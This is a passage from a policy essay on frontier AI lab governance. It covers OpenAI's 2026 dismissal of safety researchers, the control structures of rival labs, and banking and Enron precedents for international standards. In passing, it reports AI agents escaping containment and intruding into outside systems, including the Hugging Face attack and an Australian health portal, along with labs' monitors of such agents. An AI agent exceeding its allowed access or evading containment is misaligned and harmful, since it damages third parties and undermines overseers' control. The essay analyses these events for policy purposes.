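On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

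The accounts differ on almost everything else. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email.

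Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that managers were still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had kept his manager informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. By their account, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they wrote, she told the executive within minutes.

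OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A security team could reasonably worry about these messages, because they leave no record of what someone disclosed. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Without the messages or OpenAI's findings, an outsider cannot tell who is right.

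Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to explain the dismissals and to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's August answer to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. On the day of the October letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't address the allegation about the earlier warnings.

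OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for alleged leaks. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety. He later said that he had shared a harmless planning document, and that managers had resented his warning to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. In early 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed erotic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

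In each dispute, OpenAI cited a rule about conduct, and the employee had also raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. This is consistent with retaliation, but also with an honest company enforcing its rules against a few safety staff who broke them, because safety staff often have both concerns and outside contacts. An independent body with access to the evidence could determine which explanation is correct. OpenAI's safety committee could ask for such a review, but the researchers had to write to it after they had lost their jobs. California's whistleblower law gives limited help because it covers reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with outside researchers.

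### Who could stop the other labs?

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different governance structure. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Unlike OpenAI's old board, they serve alongside directors chosen by investors, so a dismissal would be less likely to surprise investors. But under the design that Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also depends on employees who could leave and on partners that rent it chips, so the trustees could face the kind of pressure that led OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023.

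Anthropic's safety policy has also changed under competitive pressure. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. That may be right, but a limit is a weak constraint if the company can revise it when rivals get close. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopts the measures depends partly on what other labs do.

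At the remaining labs, control rests with a parent company or a founder. Meta is the clearest example. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of its shares but holds close to 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each instead of one. Meta's directors could formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could replace them at the next shareholders' vote.

| Lab | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Weak point |
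|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | Altman, the board or the foundation's safety committee | The two boards overlap; staff and partners can leave |
| Anthropic | The board, with a majority chosen by the trust | Amodei or the board; a designated safety officer advises | Shareholders can change the trust; staff and partners can leave |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent company | Demis Hassabis or Alphabet's management | No independent owner or board of its own |
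| Meta | The board in form, Zuckerberg in practice | Zuckerberg or managers he appoints | One person controls the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Musk in practice, through his control of SpaceX | Musk or managers he appoints | One person controls the votes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder and main owner | Liang; China's regulator can block the public service there | One owner; published weights are beyond recall |

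DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, partly to keep control over powerful AI, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, can delay a model only as long as Alphabet's managers support him. Those managers answer to a board that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can effectively choose because they hold just over half the shareholder votes.

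Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. It didn't announce the change, and the press found out more than a year later. In January 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. No internal body stopped this in time, and the company restricted the feature only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation.

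Nothing comparable to OpenAI's record on candour and treatment of staff has been documented at most of its rivals. But OpenAI is not the only lab that has been slow to explain itself. In September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been open enough about its agents' intrusions. OpenAI's public record is also longer partly because of its structure, which allowed a board with no financial stake to challenge the chief executive. At Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, a similar loss of trust between the directors and the founder would probably end with the directors leaving quietly.

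## Would one company's leadership problems strengthen the case for international standards?

Leadership trouble at OpenAI adds only slight evidence for international standards, although it could matter more politically. An argument from a dispute inside one company to binding rules for every frontier lab needs three premises: that the world cannot rely on labs to govern themselves, that national law cannot make up for this, and that international standards could do so with acceptable drawbacks. Leadership trouble is relevant mainly to the first premise.

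### What the trouble is evidence for

OpenAI's record is useful evidence about self-governance because the company had tried harder than most to restrain its leaders. Its outside directors owned no shares and had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, yet when they did, they could not keep him out for even a week. A lab with an ordinary board or a controlling founder probably has no stronger check. But this is only one case, and OpenAI has since changed the governance structure that failed.

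American officials have restrained OpenAI's leaders at least once, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California helped to keep its nonprofit in control of the business. They could do so only because a charity was involved. No official has the same power over Meta or SpaceXAI, though a legislature could create it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home "if it so chooses".

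Whether the American government chooses to regulate its AI labs depends on American politics, and a quarrel at OpenAI is weak evidence about what it will choose. OpenAI now says it wants binding national safety rules, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). If the American government can regulate its labs but doesn't, Australia is little better off than if that government lacked the power.

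Leadership trouble adds almost nothing to the claim that international standards would work, and may even weaken it. If a chief executive misleads the company's own directors, foreign inspectors who rely on the company's reports will be no better informed. They would need direct access to staff, logs and models, which costs more and is harder to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that let third parties see confidential weights and training processes.

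Because the argument needs all three premises, stronger evidence for one of them has a limited effect. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that self-governance is inadequate, and a 50% chance that each of the other premises holds if the ones before it do. The whole argument then has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, chance of holding. If a scandal made the observer certain that self-governance is inadequate, that chance would rise to only 25%. For an observer who already put the other two premises at 90% each, it would rise from about 41% to 81%. A scandal at a lab should therefore move people who already distrust national law and think international standards workable much more than it moves everyone else.

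### Five labs and one scandal

A careful observer would keep some doubt about self-governance anyway. Suppose there are five labs, and the observer gives even chances to two possibilities. If self-governance is generally weak, each lab has a 50% chance of serious leadership trouble over some period. If it is generally sound, each has a 20% chance. Trouble at one lab does not make trouble at another more likely. The chance of trouble in at least one lab is then:

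weak: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

sound: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

So the observer should expect to hear of trouble somewhere in either case. Hearing of it raises the chance that self-governance is generally weak from 50% to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.67), or about 59%.

Now suppose the observer had picked one lab beforehand and watched only that one. The probability of trouble there is 0.5 if self-governance is generally weak and 0.2 if it is sound, so the same news raises the chance of general weakness to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. The trouble could be identical in both versions, but it is stronger evidence here because a lab picked in advance would probably have stayed out of trouble if self-governance were sound. An observer who waits for a scandal at any of the five labs is more likely to see one even if self-governance is sound.

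OpenAI falls somewhere between these versions. People had good reason to watch it before November 2023, because it had released ChatGPT and had the most unusual structure. But many of the critics who cite OpenAI today would probably have used a scandal at Google or Anthropic to make the same argument.

An observer who could examine all five labs thoroughly would learn much more:

| Labs found to be in trouble, out of five | Chance that self-governance is generally weak |
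|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 96% |

If OpenAI were the only lab in trouble, that would be evidence against a general weakness in the labs' self-governance, because a general weakness should have produced two or three such cases. But nobody has examined all five labs, and a founder with a majority of the votes can settle a dispute before anyone outside hears of it. Suppose trouble at OpenAI always becomes public, but trouble at each of the other labs does so only half the time. If the public then hears only of trouble at OpenAI, the chance of general weakness is about 55%, compared with 28% if OpenAI were known to be the only lab in trouble.

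All these percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often well-run labs get into trouble. If each lab has a 10% chance of trouble under weak self-governance and a 2% chance under sound self-governance, trouble in at least one of the five would raise the probability that self-governance is weak from 50% to 81%. The definition of trouble therefore matters. Chief executives and boards fall out in ordinary companies too, so a quarrel is weak evidence. OpenAI's threat to departing employees' shares was much more unusual and deserves more weight.

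The same arithmetic supports a better argument for outside rules. Even if self-governance is sound, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the five labs will get into trouble. If a single badly run lab could harm people everywhere, a government has reason to regulate without knowing whether labs in general are badly run. This argument was just as strong before the dismissal at OpenAI. It supports national and international rules equally unless the badly run lab is in a country that won't restrain it, in which case it favors international rules.

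Failures to contain AI agents are also better evidence of a shared problem than leadership disputes are. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an AI policy essay published that month. Within about two weeks, three of the five labs with the most computing capacity had admitted to the same kind of failure.

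### Would the standards reach the people in charge?

Most of the proposed standards apply to models, data centres or national regulators, and barely cover who runs a lab. This is partly a sensible response to bad leadership, because a model that can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus will fail a good test whether or not the chief executive is honest. A lab that has to pass outside tests therefore depends less on its leaders' character. But managers decide which version of the model testers receive, what staff may tell them and how hard the lab looks for problems. A standard would need rules about the company itself to cover those decisions. Banking regulators already use several such rules that labs could adopt.

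Whistleblower protection is the standard most relevant to OpenAI's recent disputes. Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, if an employee reports a breach of the law and is then dismissed, the employer has to prove that it had a justified reason other than the report. If a similar rule had covered the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, they would first have had to show that they had made a report the law protects. OpenAI would then have had to show a court its evidence that they had committed misconduct, which outsiders have never seen. One of the researchers says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, so the rule would need to protect disclosures to approved outside evaluators as well as to regulators.

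A standard would also have to settle which governments an employee may warn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, lists four things that any system for reporting accidents must specify: which events to report, what information to give about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. California's law protects employees who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not list foreign governments. An OpenAI employee who told Australian officials in August 2026 that an agent had been inside their health portal would have had no clear protection under that law, and Australia could not have stopped a Californian company from dismissing that person.

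An agreement between the two countries could close this gap, so cross-border protection has the strongest case of any leadership provision for being international. The labs would worry about trade secrets, and their governments about spying. Each government could ease some of these worries by naming one confidential office to receive such warnings and limiting the warnings to incidents that affect its own territory.

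An independent safety officer, modeled on a bank's chief risk officer, would deal with conflicts inside management. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, recommends that a chief risk officer have no responsibility for making profits and report directly to the board. The board should approve any decision to remove the officer, and the bank should normally announce the removal and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

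At OpenAI, which plans to have safety specialists report to research managers, such an officer could delay a training run even if those managers objected, and a chief executive who wanted to remove the officer would have to explain the decision to people outside the company. The officer would still depend on colleagues for information. If most of the staff wanted the product released, the officer might also face a revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

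Requiring labs to give notice of changes in control would burden them little. In the United States, anyone who wants to take control of a bank must normally notify its regulator 60 days in advance, and the regulator can block the purchase. A rule for labs could cover changes to charters, voting rights and the powers of safety committees, as well as sales of shares. OpenAI already has to give the two attorneys general such notice, whereas xAI dropped its public benefit status without announcing it. Notice would be more useful if the recipient could act on it, for example by reviewing the lab's licence before the change took effect.

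"Fit and proper" tests are the strictest approach. In Britain, a bank's chief executive cannot start work until regulators approve the appointment. They consider the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and can still act after the appointment.

The case of Jes Staley, who ran Barclays, shows how this works. In 2018 regulators fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but allowed him to stay. In 2023, two years after he left the bank, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts in finance for approving a letter to it that contained misleading statements. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The test gave an outside body the power to demand evidence about his candour and act on it, although it did not keep a flawed leader out of the job. OpenAI's outside directors also complained about Altman's candour, but no regulator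 had the authority to look into it.

A government that can decide who runs a bank might misuse a similar power over AI labs. A president could have a critic removed from a company whose product a billion people use, or protect a friend who ought to go. An international body would be even less suited to judging individuals, because the United States would not let Chinese officials vet the head of OpenAI, and China would not let American officials vet the heads of its labs. A practical international standard would require each state to have its own fitness test for lab leaders, with clear criteria and a right of appeal. International auditors would check only that the test existed and that the regulator used it fairly.

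None of these provisions would have solved the OpenAI board's main problem in November 2023, which was that employees and Microsoft could take the work elsewhere. No standard can force researchers to stay at a company. But if the same safety rules had applied at Microsoft, the directors would have had less to lose by letting the researchers leave.

### Two bank failures that led to international rules

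Governments' responses to past corporate failures give some idea of when a scandal produces an international rule. On 26 June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trading. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day did not receive the dollars it owed them. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015) describes a chain reaction in which banks in different countries delayed their payments to one another.

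The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, had founded what became the Basel Committee by the end of 1974, according to *History of the Basel Committee* from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. The committee first met in February 1975. That year it issued a paper known as the Concordat, which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between regulators in its home country and those in the countries where it operated.

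The response was international because the losses had crossed borders through the payment system, and a regulator in one country could not see all the operations of a bank active in several. BIS's *History* traces the committee to two collapses, Herstatt's and that of Franklin National Bank in the United States, and The Conversation describes a series of bank failures in America and Europe that summer. The governors considered an early-warning system but ended up informally sharing what they had heard.

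Another scandal, the 1982 collapse of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano, exposed one of the Concordat's gaps. The Italian authorities rescued depositors in Italy but disclaimed responsibility for the bank's Luxembourg subsidiary, according to SUNS (1992), a news bulletin on trade and development. The committee issued a revised Concordat in May 1983.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is the closest precedent for arguing from one company's leadership problems, because the case centred on fraud by the people running the bank. BCCI had its legal home in Luxembourg, ran much of its business from London and operated in about 70 countries. Regulators around the world seized it in July 1991. *International Banking* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that BCCI had used a complicated corporate structure to evade adequate supervision. The Basel Committee had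 already called for regulators to supervise each bank as a whole, agree on a capable lead supervisor and share information about problems, but they had not fully done so with BCCI.

The committee responded within a year by turning its earlier advice into minimum standards, which the FDIC (1992), the American deposit insurer, announced on 6 July 1992. The standards required every international bank to have a home regulator capable of supervising its worldwide business. A country that thought a foreign bank's home regulator fell short could restrict the bank or keep it out. This resembles the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues later proposed for AI, except that each host country judges foreign regulators itself and no central body issues certificates.

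In December 1991 the US Congress passed a law that let the Federal Reserve approve a foreign bank's new US branch only if the bank's home country supervised all of its business. GAO described this requirement as stricter than the one the Basel Committee adopted the next year.

The new standards had no legal force. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) describes them as rules that the Group of Ten's regulators "expect each other to observe". *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, concluded that they did not significantly improve international regulation and left gaps that banks could exploit. They were so difficult to put into practice that a working group had to draw up 29 further recommendations. The Basel Committee (1996) published these in a report that regulators from 140 countries endorsed.

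In 1997, six years after BCCI's closure, the committee issued 25 core principles for banking supervision, which tell regulators to assess a bank's directors and senior managers before licensing it. If frontier AI followed the same timetable, the dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 would lead to a standard covering the fitness of labs' leaders in 2032.

The Basel Committee's most widely adopted early rule came after a debt crisis rather than a corporate scandal. In 1988 the committee set a minimum for the capital that banks must hold against losses, after the Latin American debt crisis had raised doubts for years about whether their reserves were adequate. According to BIS, members also wanted to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the rule, although no treaty required it. Worries about unfair competition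 therefore contributed at least as much to international banking rules as anger about particular bankers. The comparable motive in AI is the fear of slowing down while competitors do not.

The Conversation points out that decades of work on common standards, though successful on paper, did not prevent the financial crises of 1982, the 1990s and 2008.

### Enron and the national answer

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after its executives had hidden debts in a network of partnerships. Congress held hearings, but reform stalled until June 2002, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to none in the Senate and 423 to 3 in the House, and it became law on 30 July.

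The act dealt with leadership directly. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify the accounts personally, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit. The act also protects employees who report fraud, and it created a board to inspect auditors.

Most of Enron's employees and investors were American, and Congress could fix the failure without a treaty by setting rules for companies listed on American stock markets. Those rules still reached far beyond the United States because they also covered foreign companies listed there. China refused for years to let American inspectors examine its audit firms, but relented in 2022 after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges.

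| Failure | Rule that followed | Form | Main reason for that form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt and other banks, 1974 | Basel Committee, 1974; Concordat, 1975 | International, voluntary | Losses spread across borders, and no regulator saw the whole bank |
| BCCI, 1991 | US law, 1991; minimum standards, 1992; core principles, 1997 | National, then international and voluntary | The bank had split itself between countries, and a committee already existed |
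| Enron, 2001, and WorldCom, 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | National, with reach abroad | Congress could fix the problem through American stock markets |

OpenAI's leadership disputes look more like the Enron case than the BCCI case. OpenAI is an American company, headquartered in one state and incorporated in another, and it does not hide from regulators by dividing itself among countries, as BCCI did. If it sells shares to the public, Sarbanes-Oxley will apply without any new law, although the act covers statements to investors and not the safety of models. The agents' intrusions in Australia and Germany are more like the Herstatt case, because they affected countries whose governments had no authority over the company.

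Supporters of international rules would have a stronger case if they could connect the leadership disputes to the intrusions. House Democrats have alleged that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings about monitoring because testing had to move fast. If an investigation confirmed this, it would mean the executives' decision helped cause an accident that crossed borders.

### When a scandal becomes a focusing event

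A scandal can lead a legislature to pass a law without being good evidence for that law. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible failure that pushes a problem up the agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more precisely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland meant an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to politicians and the public at almost the same time.

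Altman's dismissal in 2023 was sudden and rare, and everyone heard about it at once. But it harmed few people outside OpenAI, and no government passed a law about labs' boards because of it. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition better, since it had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse attacks could follow. The Medicare intrusion fits less well, because the Australian public didn't know about it for three months.

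Even a good fit often doesn't lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which new policy tended to follow accumulated experience of a problem rather than one-off events. This matches the cases above, where Herstatt's failure came alongside Franklin National's, and Enron led to reform only after WorldCom. But the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, because opposing groups fill the debate with rival accounts of the cause.

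How people describe an event therefore affects what follows. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for breaching its rules on sensitive information, which would make the dismissals an internal matter. The researchers presented them as a public concern in a reply titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise argue that political support for a strong response depends on whether people see an isolated failure or a wider threat.

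Groups can also use the same event to argue for opposite policies. Within a week of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Many of them had signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. Advocates of stricter rules saw the attack as a warning of what similar models could do once anyone could download them.

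The political reaction to an incident does not closely match the damage either. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* contrasts the scant attention this received with the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI received one letter from the leaders of a House subcommittee and another from fifteen Republican state attorneys general, both on 3 August. The essay suggests that the difference is partly due to how the incidents were publicized. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs prominently, while smaller security firms had supplied the details of the Mexican case. If that is right, a lab that explains its failures clearly attracts more pressure for regulation than one that buries them in a long technical document. Labs would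 have less to gain from keeping quiet if they had to report incidents in a standard format.

Whether a crisis leads to an international agreement also depends on whose interests it threatens. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. They concluded that comprehensive international rules are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers in similar ways and capable institutions already exist. They recommend preparing treaty texts in advance and giving AI safety institutes formal powers for emergencies.

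A leadership crisis at OpenAI hurts one American company. It would give China's government little reason to accept limits on its own labs, and that government might be glad to see a competitor distracted. An AI agent that disrupted payments in New York and Shanghai on the same day would give both the American and Chinese governments a reason to act.

### What can go wrong with an argument from scandal

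Rules that legislators write in response to one scandal may not suit the next company. People also disagree about what went wrong. Someone who thinks OpenAI's board acted recklessly in 2023 might want a rule requiring directors to consult investors before dismissing a chief executive. Someone who thinks the board was right but powerless might want a guarantee that directors can act in secret and without investors' approval. Neither rule would change much at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

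Haste makes this worse. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws only give existing programmes more money. In a paper for a 2018 workshop, Birkland questioned whether focusing events speed up policies that address the real problem. A legislature responding to the 2026 dismissals could easily pass a rule about access to executives' inboxes without changing how agents are monitored.

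The debate may also become one about personalities. If the public question is whether Sam Altman is trustworthy, the obvious remedy is to replace him, and the case for rules would lose much of its force once he left. His successor would still face the same competitors and pressure to launch, and would depend on the same kind of partners for computing power. The argument would also draw in people with grudges. Elon Musk, who asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman, runs a competing lab with weaker internal checks than OpenAI's. A standard that seemed to serve one side of that feud would be harder to defend in Congress, and even harder to present to China as neutral.

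Drafters can guard against both dangers by testing each provision against labs that had no part in the scandal. A duty to give notice of changes in control would apply equally well to OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, as would protection for an employee who warns a foreign government about an escaped AI agent. A rule about how a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive would apply to OpenAI and almost no other lab, so it belongs in an agreement between OpenAI and the two attorneys general, who can already enforce it.
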